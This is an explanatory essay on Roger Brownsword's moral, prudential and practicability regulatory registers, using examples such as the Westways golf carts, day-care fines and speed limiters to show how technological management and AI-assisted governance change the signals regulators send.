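# Roger Brownsword's three regulatory registers: moral, prudential and practicability signals

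## What are the three regulatory registers?

Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar at King's College London and Bournemouth University, uses "regulatory register" to mean the kind of signal a regulator uses to engage people's reasons for acting. He identifies three. A regulator can signal that an act is wrong (the moral register), that it is against the interests of the person considering it (the prudential register), or that the person cannot do it (the register of practicability or possibility). Brownsword is responding to a problem in his own discipline, which is that lawyers study rules while what people do depends more and more on the design of buildings, vehicles and software. In his 2019 book *Law, Technology and Society*, he tries to bring rules and design into one field of study.

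### The regulatory environment

The regulatory environment, in Brownsword's terms, is everything that regulators use to steer conduct in a setting, both rules and designed features. A regulator, for him, can be a government, a company or a private club. Regulatees are the people whose conduct it tries to steer.

Brownsword's best example is perhaps the airport. Passengers there face many rules, about parking, smoking and unattended bags. The building's layout also leads them from check-in through security to the gate, and anyone who wants to board the plane has in practice to follow it. Hotels do something similar when the lift runs only for guests with a key card. The criminologists Clifford Shearing and Phillip Stenning observed that the vehicles at Disney World both carry visitors around and keep them out of some places. Brownsword argues that this kind of control is no longer peculiar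 to theme parks.

The smoking rule is normative: it concerns what passengers ought to do, and a passenger can still light a cigarette. The layout of the terminal is non-normative, because it settles what passengers can do. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, describes law accordingly as one set of tools among several, some of which work through "ought" and others, at their hardest, only through "can" and "cannot". (Other legal theorists dispute that design is really non-normative.)

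### Three kinds of signal

The definitions in the 2019 book all concern some act, x, that a regulator wants to discourage or encourage. For an act that the regulator wants to discourage, they run roughly as follows:

- Moral register: the regulator signals that regulatees ought not to do x, by standards of right action.
- Prudential register: the regulator signals that doing x is against the regulatees' own interests, for example because a penalty will follow.
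- Register of practicability or possibility: the regulator arranges things so that regulatees cannot do x, or cannot reasonably do it.

The moral and prudential registers are both normative, but they offer different kinds of reasons for acting. An example that Brownsword (2006) uses to discuss free will in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* helps to show this. A woman out in a storm may take shelter for prudential reasons, or give up the shelter to a child for moral ones. If the wind simply blows her over, she has not chosen anything. Someone who comes up against a locked door is somewhere between choosing and being blown over, because she reasons only far enough to conclude that she cannot get through.

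The words "cannot reasonably" widen the register of practicability a good deal. An airline passenger can physically turn round and leave the security zone, but would miss the flight. One could describe that as a prudential signal with a very serious consequence, and the border between the two registers does seem to blur here. The airport falls on the practicability side because the track is just the way to the plane, and nobody presents missing the flight as a penalty for a forbidden act.

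### The carts at Westways

Brownsword illustrates the registers with an invented golf club, Westways, where carts can damage the greens, the closely mown turf around the holes. At first the club has no formal rule about this, but members share an informal understanding that carts stay off the greens out of consideration for everyone else who plays there. The dominant signal is therefore moral. Brownsword also takes a real example of informal order from the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain. When the Dutch city of Drachten removed its traffic signs and parking meters, motorists, cyclists and pedestrians responded by behaving responsibly and communicating with each other.

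Next, Westways adopts a rule against taking carts onto the greens and fines members who break it. The club still disapproves, so the moral signal remains, but the fine adds a prudential one. Which signal dominates depends largely on how members interpret the fine. Some will see it as a mark of disapproval and others as the price of a short cut, a reaction also seen in a much-cited study of fines at day-care centres.

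Then the club installs CCTV. The cameras improve its chances of catching offenders but add nothing to the moral case for sparing the greens, so the prudential register now dominates. Finally, Westways turns to carts that stop themselves before they reach a green. Members can no longer choose whether to drive onto the greens, so neither consideration nor fear of the fine plays a part, and the signal belongs to the register of practicability or possibility.

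The club's aim stays the same throughout the story, but the mix of the three registers changes. Brownsword calls this mix the complexion of the regulatory environment. Two golf clubs might have equally perfect greens but quite different complexions, so inspecting the turf wouldn't show which mix each club uses.

A single measure can send more than one signal, so Brownsword distinguishes primary from secondary signals. By enacting a criminal law against assault, for example, legislators signal first that assault is wrong and second that anyone who commits it will face punishment. A citizen may respond to either signal, or to both. For some offences, the prudential signal probably comes first. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts were willing to convict sellers of adulterated food and polluters of waterways without proof of intent or negligence, and Brownsword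 describes this liability as mostly no more than a tax on business. A factory owner who hears of a new offence of this type is likely to think about the cost before right and wrong.

### Why cameras stay on the normative side

Brownsword classifies regulatory measures by whether regulatees can still do what the regulator wants to prevent. He therefore groups CCTV with an unwritten understanding among golfers rather than with self-stopping carts, even though cameras and carts are both technology.

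Suppose, for illustration, that the fine at Westways is £50 and that a member who drives across a green has a one in ten chance of having to pay it. The expected cost of the short cut is then £5. If cameras raise the chance to eight in ten, the expected cost rises to £40, and fewer members will think the short cut worth it. But a member in a great hurry can still drive across and pay, and a considerate member can still choose to keep off the green for the sake of the other players. The self-stopping cart leaves neither of them a choice, because it stops regardless of what they would pay or whether they meant to cross.

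In his 2006 article, Brownsword makes a related distinction according to when regulators intervene. If they use technology before the act, people cannot do wrong. If they use it to detect offences and identify offenders, people can do wrong but cannot get away with it. If they use it at the correction stage, offenders cannot do wrong again. Surveillance belongs to the detection stage. He warns, however, that a threat of near-certain detection and punishment would dominate most people's practical reasoning and leave little room for moral reasons. Surveillance can therefore push a regulatory environment very far towards the prudential while remaining, strictly speaking, normative.

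### From a regulator's view to a design

The self-stopping cart is an example of what Brownsword calls technological management. This is control through automation or the design of products or places, which removes an option or takes people out of the process instead of telling them what to do. An "alco-lock" removes the option of drink-driving by keeping a car from starting if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A fully automatic car takes people out of the process, since it has no driver who could be drunk. Brownsword (2005), in *Code, control, and choice*, remarked that such a car would supersede the lock. Technology can also add options, as aircraft did by letting people fly, but technological management characteristically takes away options that people already had, sometimes in exchange for new ones.

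In *Law, Technology and Society* he sets out in five steps how a regulator's view becomes a design:

1. A regulator has a view about x: people should have to do it, should be free to do it, or should not do it.
2. The regulator could express this view in a rule.
3. The regulator opts for technological management instead, or directs somebody else to use it.
4. The purpose is to turn the view into a practical design, so that people's conduct matches what the rule would have laid down.
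5. People then find themselves in surroundings where the immediate signals concern what they can and cannot do, and the "ought" behind the design is no longer on the surface.

The choice between a rule and a design came up in public after a drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018. Hardly anyone doubted that people should not fly drones near airports. The British government responded with rules, announcing new police powers and a wider no-fly zone. Brownsword recounts that others looked for a technology that would make such flights impossible in practice, which would have moved the response to the third step and beyond.

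Brownsword calls the scheme highly schematic. It leaves open how much the regulator discloses and how much debate comes before the design, and he accepts that both vary from one regulator to another. Drivers know that somebody put a speed bump there on purpose, but a person whom profiling software keeps out of a shop may have no idea what view led to the exclusion. The scheme also seems to fit requirements and prohibitions better than permissions, because there is nothing for a design to ensure when people are free to do x or not.

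### Soft and hard technologies

Many technologies fall between the bare rule and the self-stopping cart, and Brownsword places them on a spectrum from soft to hard. Devices that give advice sit towards the soft end, such as a roadside sign that flashes when a vehicle is speeding, a message above the motorway that it is time for a break, or a car that sounds a caution when its sensors detect that the driver has been drinking. Surveillance seems to belong closer to the hard end, since it adds the prospect of a penalty. All of these technologies support rules, and the signals remain normative.

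In a shop, technology can support the rule against theft or replace it. An alarm that sounds when somebody carries unpaid goods through the exit supports the rule, because the thief can keep running. Under full technological management, the exit doors would stay shut until the customer had paid. Brownsword adds that the entrance might also stay shut to people whose profiles rate them poorly for honesty or ability to pay. By the same reasoning, a golf cart that only beeped near the green would be at the soft end with the flashing road sign, while the cart that stops is at the hard end with the alco-lock.

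Regulators can place such technology outside people or inside them. Brownsword describes three ideal types of regulatory environment, which he also presents as generations. In the first, regulators rely only on norms, though they may use technology to support those norms. In the second, they also steer people through designed places, products and automated processes, as at the airport or in the final stage at Westways. In the third, the design is inside the people being regulated. His 2006 article mentions the possibility of genetically engineering people to remove any predisposition towards violence.

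These are simplified models, and an actual setting may combine features of more than one. The third type is also somewhat harder to describe as a signal, because the people it regulates may not notice it. A golfer can feel the cart stop, but someone whose genes regulators had altered before birth might never come up against a "cannot", because she would never want to do x. Brownsword made a similar point in 2006, when he wrote that regulators who bypass practical reason may solve a problem that regulatees are not even aware of.

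### Where the idea came from

The starting point was the work of Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who argued in the 1990s that software code can regulate conduct online as law does elsewhere. For example, someone can use a password to keep intruders out of a computer system instead of relying on a law against trespass. Lessig wrote that people obey code "because one can do nothing else".

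Brownsword's 2005 article took this thought beyond software, partly through an imagined choice between an "East coast" community with a mix of regulatory methods and a "West coast" one with only technological control. In a footnote, he suggested reserving "law" for the moral ideal type of regulation, "regulation" for any steering that engages people's practical reason, and "code" for steering that bypasses it. This is close to the later classification, but prudential signals have no category of their own. In another note he used the term "regulatory pitch", a musical metaphor close to "register". He also defined regulators more narrowly then, including governmental bodies from local to international but not corporations or associations, so a golf club's committee would not have counted.

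Brownsword's 2006 sequel contrasts moral with prudential reasons at some length but does not yet call them registers. *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (Brownsword, 2008) asks how regulators could respond to new technologies without weakening the conditions of a moral community. Brownsword had brought all three kinds of signal together by his 2009 lecture *Regulating Technologies*, which the Oxford Internet Institute recorded. According to an account of the lecture for the Society for Computers and Law (SCL, 2009), he spoke of signals about the right thing to do, about self-interest and about what is possible. He illustrated the range of methods with seat belts: social pressure to wear one, punishment for not wearing one, and a car that will not move until the belt is on.

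That account does not use the word "register", and the date of the name is less certain than the date of the idea. The most likely place for its first use is the 2011 article *Lost in Translation*, which Brownsword later cited when contrasting instruments that concern what people ought to do with those that concern only what they can do. The three registers had their present names by the 2019 book at the latest.

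## Why would a drift from moral to design-based signals threaten a moral community?

Every golfer at Westways might keep off the greens at each stage of the club's history, and on Brownsword's view the club could still have lost something by the end. He is concerned with what happens when regulators rely less on telling people what is right, more on making wrongdoing costly, and finally on making it impossible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

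1. In a moral community, people try to do the right thing freely and for the right reason.
2. Prudential signals, if they are strong enough, can crowd out the right reason.
3. Technological management removes the option of doing wrong, and with it the chance to do right freely.
4. Where either of these things has happened, good conduct no longer shows that people are acting as moral agents.
5. A drift from moral to prudential signals, and then to design, can therefore wear away the conditions for a moral community, even if everyone behaves better than before.

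There is a gap between the last two steps. A considerate golfer in a self-stopping cart is still considerate, even if nobody can tell from watching the cart. To reach the conclusion, Brownsword also needs to claim that people learn to do right for the right reason only if they sometimes have the chance to do wrong. He holds something like this view. *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* (2017) includes the conditions for developing moral agency, as well as practising it, among the things that regulators must protect.

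### When a penalty displaces a moral reason

A fine leaves people free to do wrong, but it can change their reason for not doing it. As evidence, Brownsword cites *A Fine is a Price*, in which the economists Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether a fine would reduce late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. The economists first counted late parents for four weeks without a fine. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, small beside the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and kept it for twelve weeks. The other four centres served as controls. Lateness stayed about the same at the controls but increased significantly at the six centres with the fine, and it did not fall again there after the fine ended.

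The usual interpretation is that parents came to see the fine as the price of extra child care. A parent who had once felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that she had paid for the time. This would support Brownsword's argument, but Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information. Parents and centres had an incomplete contract, which did not specify what would happen to people who were often late. Parents may have learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. If so, some parents had been acting on prudential reasons all along and only revised their estimate of the penalty. Attendance records alone cannot show which explanation is right.

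Later research has not settled the matter. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, presented the day-care case to people in an online survey and ran a second survey about reporting income for tax. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms, and asked about their reasons as well as their likely conduct. In both surveys fines reduced the misconduct, and respondents returned to their earlier behaviour once the fine ended. They found very little evidence that fines crowded out social motives. They accept that a survey is not a field experiment, and people may well describe their punctuality more favourably than a teacher would. Still, the questions about reasons bear more directly on Brownsword's claim than the rate of lateness does, because a fine could end lateness and still crowd out consideration for the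 teachers.

In *Incentives and Motivation Crowd-Out*, Karing, Finetti and Kuloszewski (2024) followed up parents in Sierra Leone three years after some randomly selected clinics had rewarded timely vaccination by giving children bracelets. Eligibility for a bracelet with an earlier child reduced parents' motivation with later children. Crowding out therefore seems to happen in some settings, but not necessarily wherever a regulator adds a penalty.

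Brownsword's argument about surveillance relies less on such experiments. In Plato's *Republic*, the Ring of Gyges makes its wearer invisible, so he can do wrong without risking punishment. Brownsword thinks moral reason matters most in this situation, because the wearer has no prudential reason to hold back. Near-certain detection creates the opposite situation, in which people would mostly do the right thing out of fear.

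This seems plausible for someone undecided about whether to steal, but it is less obvious for someone who would never have stolen, because an honest customer does not become dishonest when a shop installs a camera. The camera does make it harder for her, or anyone else, to know whether she is acting out of honesty or because of the camera. It may also give a less honest customer fewer chances to become honest.

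### When design removes the choice

Brownsword illustrates the move from penalties to design with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes Ludovico's Technique, a form of aversion therapy that conditions him to behave well. A chaplain who sees the results objects that although Alex no longer does wrong, he can no longer make moral choices either. Dr Brodsky, who pioneered the technique, replies that he is concerned only with cutting crime.

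Brownsword broadly agrees with the chaplain but rejects his most provocative claim, that it is better to choose to do wrong than to be conditioned to do right. Alex and his victims have to be alive before any of them can lead a moral life. Brownsword claims only that it is better to choose to do right, for the right reason, than to do right through conditioning. This is much easier to accept, partly because nobody comes to harm in either case. But he recognises that a person who is free to choose right is also free to choose wrong, so other people are still at risk.

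In his 2005 article, Brownsword extends the problem from a single offender to two communities, the East coast and the West coast. The East coast uses a mix of regulatory methods, and people like Alex remain a danger there. The West coast relies purely on technological control, which leaves no place for them. To make the West coast as attractive as he can, Brownsword stipulates that its regulators always mean well and will even build in whatever moral code the person choosing between the coasts prefers. He still could not bring himself to choose it, writing that "there is a sense that the West Coast is a place to avoid". A year later he wondered whether he had really believed in regulators who would act like saints for ever.

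Brownsword's 2006 article describes three layers of moral choice. People choose to aspire to a moral life, they take part in setting their community's standards, and they choose to follow those standards instead of acting on other considerations. West coast citizens have none of these choices, and Brownsword describes the loss of any one as a denial of human dignity.

A single piece of technological management need not go so far. The members of Westways could debate and vote on whether to buy self-stopping carts, and would then lose only the choice of whether to comply. How much a community loses therefore depends a good deal on how regulators arrive at a design. In his 2005 article, Brownsword cites similar doubts from Lee Tien, an American lawyer, who observed that people tend to perceive architectural controls as conditions rather than rules they can obey or disobey. Tien worried that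 regulators could use such controls to enact norms without the public deliberation that people expect of law.

Brownsword also draws on Ian Kerr, a Canadian legal scholar who wrote about digital locks and the "automation of virtue". He takes from Kerr the point that moral virtue is not something to automate. A digital lock might stop someone from copying a film, for example, but it would not make her more honest.

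Design can also stop people from breaking a rule when they have good reason to. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the technology writer Evgeny Morozov discusses Rosa Parks, who in 1955 refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Morozov points out that the confrontation arose because the seating system was inefficient. The driver could not predict how many white passengers would board, so he had to move the boundary between the sections as the bus filled. If a computer had predicted the numbers and allocated the seats in advance, the driver might never have ordered Parks to move.

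This example supports Brownsword's argument better than Alex does. Alex's freedom to do wrong is of no use to his victims, whereas Parks's refusal helped other people who suffered under the same unjust rule. Brownsword concedes that technological management would not end dissent. People could protest before regulators adopt a design, hack it afterwards, or disobey indirectly by breaking another law to draw attention to their cause. These are perhaps poorer options for most people, since hacking takes skill and early protest requires knowing what regulators are planning.

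### Could regulators combine the two coasts?

Brownsword considers two proposals for bringing some technology to the East coast without giving up moral choice. One would let regulators use technology to detect offences and bring offenders to court, but never to prevent an offence. Alex would be free to commit any crime and could expect punishment for every one. Reliable detection would undermine moral choice for the reason already given. The proposal also exposes the public to serious violence, because Alex may "obey or pay" for murder just as for minor mischief. Hopeless repeat offenders would be given the same option again and again, although they have shown that they do not take it seriously.

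The other proposal starts from security. Regulators may design out the most dangerous acts, provided that the community sees no room for debate about their wrongness. For lesser offences, surveillance must not be unduly intrusive, and regulators may treat offenders with something like Ludovico's Technique only with their informed consent. Under this proposal, Alex could still be a nuisance but could not seriously hurt anyone.

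Brownsword finds it plausible to reserve technological controls for serious crime. His objection is that the moral case for respecting other people is most compelling where their lives and basic interests are at stake. If regulators remove people's choice in exactly those cases, people are left to practise morality on trivial matters and may lose sight of why respect matters at all. Brownsword mentions the reverse option, using technology against petty annoyances and leaving serious crime as a test of character, but he doubts that East coast citizens would think it sensible.

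Brownsword also considers moving the technology to the potential victims. Everyone would wear a light, non-removable flak jacket made with nanotechnology, and anyone who attacked them would feel as if he had hit a brick wall. Alex could still choose to attack, but he would hurt only himself. Brownsword thinks this probably fails as well, because an attack that cannot injure its target is hardly the same wrong, and Alex could not learn from it what it means to spare someone. If so, moral learning depends on other people being at real risk, an uncomfortable result for anyone defending the East coast.

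Finally, he compares the West coast with an improved East coast, where most people do the right thing for the right reason and crime is rare. The East coast now seems preferable, since it is just as safe and its citizens keep their say in public decisions. But Brownsword observes that people in such secure communities would mostly be getting on with their lives, and morality would slip into the background on both coasts. He admits that his second article, like the first, reaches no decisive conclusion.

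### Gewirth's argument

The difficulty is partly whether a moral life has value in itself or only as a means of keeping people safe. If it is only a means, regulators have no reason to prefer it to a technology that keeps people safer. If it has value in itself, West coast critics may reply that East coast citizens are merely attached to their own customs.

Brownsword looks for a solution in the work of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, author of *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose needs some freedom and well-being, whatever the purpose. She must therefore claim these for herself and hold that others should not take them away. Because she bases this claim simply on being an agent, she must accept the same claim from everyone else who acts for purposes, or contradict herself. On this argument, agents are rationally bound to respect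 one another's basic conditions of agency, and doing so is more than a local custom.

Brownsword describes the argument as complex and contested. Critics have questioned whether needing something commits a person to claiming a right to it. Even if the argument succeeds, it may not rule out the West coast, where people already act in ways that respect others' agency because they cannot act otherwise.

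Brownsword distinguishes "act morality", which requires only that conduct conform to moral requirements, from "agent morality", which requires people to try sincerely to do what they judge to be right. He argues that nobody is morally omniscient, so in practice agent morality may be all that people have. He concludes that regulators should be extremely cautious about designs that might prevent a person from doing what she believes in good faith to be her duty. This argument is quite persuasive where the right answer is in dispute, but less so for a random assault, which hardly anyone thinks is a duty. He leaves open whether it would matter if morally omniscient regulators coded people to behave correctly.

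### Who pays for the freedom to do wrong?

The most serious problem for the argument is that victims bear most of the harm of keeping wrongdoing possible. Brownsword himself stresses that no punishment can make up for the loss of a life, and that people who live in fear cannot do much with their freedom. He imagines reformers who set Alex on the right road, only for another young offender to choose him as a first victim. Since Brownsword has already agreed that life comes before moral life, it is hard to see how the drift argument alone could justify leaving a preventable murder possible. He does later make exceptions for safety and essential infrastructure.

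There may also be less moral motivation to lose than the argument assumes. Many people perhaps obey the law out of fear or habit, in which case near-certain punishment would only extend their reliance on non-moral reasons. Brownsword answers that a modest risk of punishment still leaves room for moral reasons, and that a community which hopes to improve needs this room. But this answer concerns what people might become, and without some idea of how many act on moral reasons now, it is difficult to say how much moral motivation a given camera or lock would remove.

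Brownsword also considers the possibility that nobody has a "real choice", because science might show that material causes fully determine what people do. He replies that this would undermine the West coast approach too, since its regulators suppose that they are freely choosing the right design. Determinism therefore gives no special support to that approach, but his reply does not rescue the idea of free moral choice, and he says he does not know how to resolve the philosophical question.

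In his 2017 article, Brownsword acknowledges that the precise nature and scope of the harm from this drift need further inquiry, and that it is unclear at what point technological management would begin to crowd out moral reason. People have used locks and safes for centuries, apparently without destroying moral community, and even a heavily managed society might leave people plenty of chances to do right freely. Brownsword answers that concerted management by the state differs from isolated private precautions. He adds that a change from cool to warm to hot is also a matter of degree, yet nobody is comfortable at every temperature. The comparison is fair, but people know roughly when heat becomes dangerous, and Brownsword does not identify a similar point for technological management.

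Brownsword's main reply to this uncertainty is precautionary. He starts from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics object that such precaution ignores the benefits people give up. Brownsword thinks this objection fails when the threat is to the "commons", the conditions people need in order to exist and act at all, among which he counts the conditions for moral development. Because other activities depend on the commons, it is rational to lose some benefit from an activity to avoid the risk of losing the commons. Each community with moral aspirations must then judge for itself how cautious to be.

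This reply depends on treating the opportunity for moral choice as comparable to clean air or physical safety, which a utilitarian, for example, might well refuse to do. It also has less force against technologies that protect life, because they support the commons too. Brownsword suggests that the conditions for existence should, at first sight, take priority over those for agency, although he leaves the question open. Someone proposing a device to prevent killings could therefore also appeal to precaution. The precautionary case seems strongest against technologies that offer only convenience or lower costs, such as the carts at Westways.

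## When does he accept control by design, and what follows for AI?

Brownsword accepts some locks and automatic gates. In the third chapter of *Law, Technology and Society*, he separates three purposes for technological management: preventing intentional wrongs, improving health, safety and the environment, and protecting the generic infrastructure, which he also calls the commons. His argument about moral community is stronger against some of these purposes than others.

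### Wrongdoing, safety and infrastructure

Brownsword thinks the moral drawbacks of technological management are greatest when it prevents intentional wrongs, as shop doors do when they stay shut until customers have paid.

Safety measures mostly deal with accidents. A guard on a factory machine, for example, keeps a tired worker from touching the blade by accident. For Brownsword, such measures mainly raise familiar questions about whether regulators may protect adults from themselves and how to weigh safety against other interests. He puts driverless cars in this group because he treats them as a way to make roads safer, not as a form of crime control.

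The United States had an argument of this kind over the seat-belt interlock, a device that immobilised a car if people had not fastened their belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that interlocks would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries, but Congress rejected them in 1974. Brownsword takes the story from Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's book *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). Supporters compared the interlock to vaccines and to guards on machines. The comparisons only alarmed opponents, who thought regulators could extend the same logic to almost anything and who saw the car as a private space. On this account the debate was about liberty, and nobody seems to have worried that drivers would lose the chance to fasten their belts for the right reason.

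The classification depends on the regulator's aim, which is a weakness if the concern is moral choice. A driver who has always kept to the speed limit out of consideration for pedestrians loses that choice in a driverless car, whether the regulator wanted fewer crashes or fewer offences. Brownsword could reply that she has plenty of other ways to be considerate. That seems right for one device, but less so when regulators introduce many, each for the sake of safety.

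He is most willing to accept a technological fix when it protects the generic infrastructure, because no community, moral or otherwise, can exist without it. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) says this infrastructure includes respect for the limits of the planet, peaceful coexistence and a setting that supports human agency. A fix might protect one of these and damage another. Permanent surveillance of everyone, for example, might keep the peace but leave people little room to direct their own lives.

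Brownsword also warns that regulators can stretch the word "infrastructure" to justify any control. Governments use it for roads and power stations, and a company might use it for its own website. In his 2025 article, he partly guards against this by requiring the basic conditions to be strictly neutral between people and their purposes. Breathable air passes this test because everyone needs it, whatever their aims, while the greens at Westways fail because only golfers need them. Computer networks are a harder case because many people now depend on them to get paid or see a doctor, but for most of history people lived and pursued their aims without them. A regulator could make a decent argument for including them, and might then feel entitled to control much else by design.

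### The triple licence

Brownsword's general condition for accepting a technological measure is what he calls the "triple licence". The measure has to pass three tests:

- It must be compatible with the generic infrastructure, including the conditions for agency.
- It must be compatible with the community's fundamental values, such as those in its constitution or a declaration of human rights.
- It must strike an acceptable balance between the interests of the community's members.

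The tests correspond to three levels of responsibility that Brownsword described in an interview with Peruzzo, Vilaça and colleagues (2025), *On Technological Innovation, Inequality, Regulations and Governance*. He asked them to imagine humans arriving on Earth for the first time, with the technology of 2024 and very different plans for their lives. They form separate communities, some of which want much more technology than others. They all agree on only one thing, which is to do nothing that would damage the conditions for living on Earth and forming communities there. After that, each community stays true to its own values and settles its everyday conflicts as best it can.

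These levels have what the philosopher John Rawls called lexical priority, which means an argument at a higher level always outweighs one at a lower level. A company therefore cannot reject precautions against a threat to the planet on the grounds that they would be expensive.

Brownsword does not apply the triple licence to the seat-belt interlock, but it helps explain what was at stake. The device hardly threatened the generic infrastructure. If Americans regarded the privacy of a car as a fundamental value, the interlock would have failed the second test, however many lives it saved. If they merely disliked the device, their dislike would be one interest to balance against 7,000 deaths a year, and the interlock would probably have passed. Brownsword leaves it to the community to rank its values, so the result depends on that ranking.

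He has a practical reason for doing so. After writing about the East and West coasts in 2005, he asked many people which they would choose. Unlike him, most decided easily, and about as many chose the technological West coast as the East. He suggested to Peruzzo and colleagues that people with similar preferences might make such decisions together, perhaps locally. One of the interviewers, Murilo Vilaça, objected that in parts of Brazil local decisions would leave women under patriarchal control. Brownsword agreed that decentralising power can give it to a group with regressive views. Technological management could raise a similar problem, because a West coast majority might impose it on neighbours who would rather accept the risks.

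### Speeding in three registers

Speeding illustrates how the registers relate to the purposes. Brownsword discusses only speed control built into the car, but his definitions are easy to apply to the other stages.

Suppose a street has a limit of 30 miles per hour because children play nearby. A driver who slows down for the children's sake is responding to a moral signal. If the council puts up a speed camera and fines offenders, it adds a prudential signal, and some drivers will slow down for the camera and speed up again after it. If the car cannot go above 30, the signal is one of practicability. The children are about equally safe whenever the car is doing 30, but the driver has chosen that speed only in the first two cases.

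In March 2019 newspapers reported that the European Union planned automatic speed limiters for all new cars. Brownsword interpreted the proposal as technological management, because he understood that the limiters would keep vehicles within the speed limit. He said the proposal's purpose was road safety rather than crime control.

The law that followed, the EU's General Safety Regulation, is milder. The EU adopted it later in 2019, and it has required "intelligent speed assistance" in new models of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The system works out the speed limit from cameras or maps. If the driver exceeds the limit, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or reduce its own speed, depending on the manufacturer's choice. The driver must be able to go faster than the system prompts. She can also switch it off, although it comes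 on again the next time she starts the car.

Speed assistance stays on the normative side of Brownsword's line, near the soft end of his spectrum, because the driver can override it. It is not clearly prudential, since ignoring the warning brings no penalty. It reminds the driver of the limit and leaves her to supply the reason for obeying, which might be children's safety or the next speed camera. The interlock that Congress rejected in 1974 was a much harder technology because it would not let an unbelted driver set off. It was therefore closer to technological management than what European drivers now have. If the EU removed the override, the same equipment would move into the practicability register with no visible change to the car.

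### Three ways AI can enter governance

Regulators can use AI for different jobs, so it does not belong to any one register. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, summarise a distinction from Brownsword's later work between technology that assists humans who govern by rules, technology that takes over decisions under those rules, and technology that manages conduct directly by making violations impossible. Brownsword does not assign registers to these three uses, so this report assigns them below using his definitions.

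#### Assisting people who enforce rules

When AI helps the police to detect offences, it strengthens the prudential signal. Brownsword's (2024) retelling of the Westways story in *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* shows why this could matter. In this version, the club's cameras fail. They do not cover the whole course, and old Joe, who watches the monitors, will ignore an offence in exchange for a couple of beers. They also unintentionally catch members cheating at golf, and the members vote to remove the cameras. Software that watched every green could not be bribed. It would make the threat of a fine far more believable, and would presumably catch even more of the cheating.

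AI can also advise those who decide punishment. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to less serious charges. A program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend, and the trial court took this into account when it ruled out probation. The state's Supreme Court held that judges may "consider" such a score but may not "rely" on it to determine the sentence. Brownsword cites the case as an example of AI assisting judges without replacing them, though he wonders whether judges will keep a critical distance in practice. The law's message to would-be offenders stays much the same, because a human court still condemns the crime and sets the penalty.

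#### Taking over decisions

eBay uses automation to settle millions of small disputes a year. Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that this could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, since a buyer's legal right to decent goods is worth little if enforcing it costs more than the goods. He worries about decisions like bail, where an algorithm might deny bail to a defendant who never learns why, and might reproduce the old bias against poorer people while appearing neutral.

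Automated decisions leave the regulatory environment normative, because people can still break a rule that a machine applies. But automation may change the signals. A penalty works as a prudential signal only if people have some idea of what triggers it, and a defendant who is refused bail without explanation can't learn from the refusal what to do differently. The moral signal could also weaken. A judge who convicts someone of assault expresses the community's disapproval, whereas an automatic fine may seem more like a bill, as a fine apparently did to some of the parents in Haifa.

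Brownsword comes close to this point in his 2024 article, where he asks which offences a machine might handle. He doubts that AI could easily recognise criminal intent. But many regulatory offences require no proof of intent and are usually punished with a fine, so he asks why people who accept this kind of liability should not also accept automated decisions. The registers suggest a further reason to start with these offences, because if liability for them is mostly a tax on business, it carries little moral signal that automation could weaken.

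Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and Brownsword describes it as a red line. He expects that line to hold for some time in places where people have had bad experiences with automation, such as the Netherlands and Australia. Dutch tax officials used an algorithm that wrongly marked parents as likely benefit fraudsters. In Australia, an automated scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it.

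#### Technological management proper

Automated filters and access controls can remove options. Brownsword's examples include an airport gate that opens only after a computer has matched a passenger's face. In the 2024 article he repeats his old objection about the loss of moral choice, but he also says that people might accept such control for security or safety, as long as they keep asking whether it is compatible with their values and with the generic infrastructure.

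The register of an online filter depends on when it acts. In its 2019 white paper on online harms, which Brownsword cites as an example of the search for technological solutions, the British government called for technology that would remove terrorist content within an hour of its appearance, stop people from uploading it again and, where possible, keep new content from reaching users. People can still publish if their content is removed within an hour, but a block on uploading takes away that option. The same software could do both, so knowing that a platform uses AI to moderate content is not enough to identify the register.

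How a filter for terrorist content is classified also depends on the purpose the regulator gives for it. Posting such content is an intentional wrong, which puts the filter in the group with the greatest moral drawback. But the regulator could also say that the filter protects peaceful coexistence and so belongs with the generic infrastructure. Both descriptions seem fair, but Brownsword's scheme gives the regulator a strong reason to prefer the second. This is presumably why Brownsword worries about stretching the term "generic infrastructure".

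### From registers to good governance

In his 2022 book, *Rethinking Law, Regulation and Technology*, Brownsword assumed for the sake of argument a conventional view of law as a state's rules, and considered how far ideals such as the rule of law could survive if regulators used technology instead of rules. He now places that book at the end of the "first arc" of work on law and technology. He proposes that lawyers should start from governance, of which law is only one kind, and notes that this brings him very close to the philosopher Seth Lazar, who had criticised him for treating government by laws as fundamental.

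Brownsword (2025) develops this proposal at book length in *Law, Technology and Governance*. He sorts "governance projects" into normative, non-normative and hybrid ones, and judges them all by a standard of good governance. This keeps the distinction between "ought" and "can" but pays less attention to the one between moral and prudential signals. "Five conversations" has the same emphasis. It discusses when people should respect imperfect laws, and argues that those who govern should not put efficiency ahead of legitimacy. The old argument now appears mainly in the description of one possible future, in which technological solutions push moral reasoning to the margins of community life.

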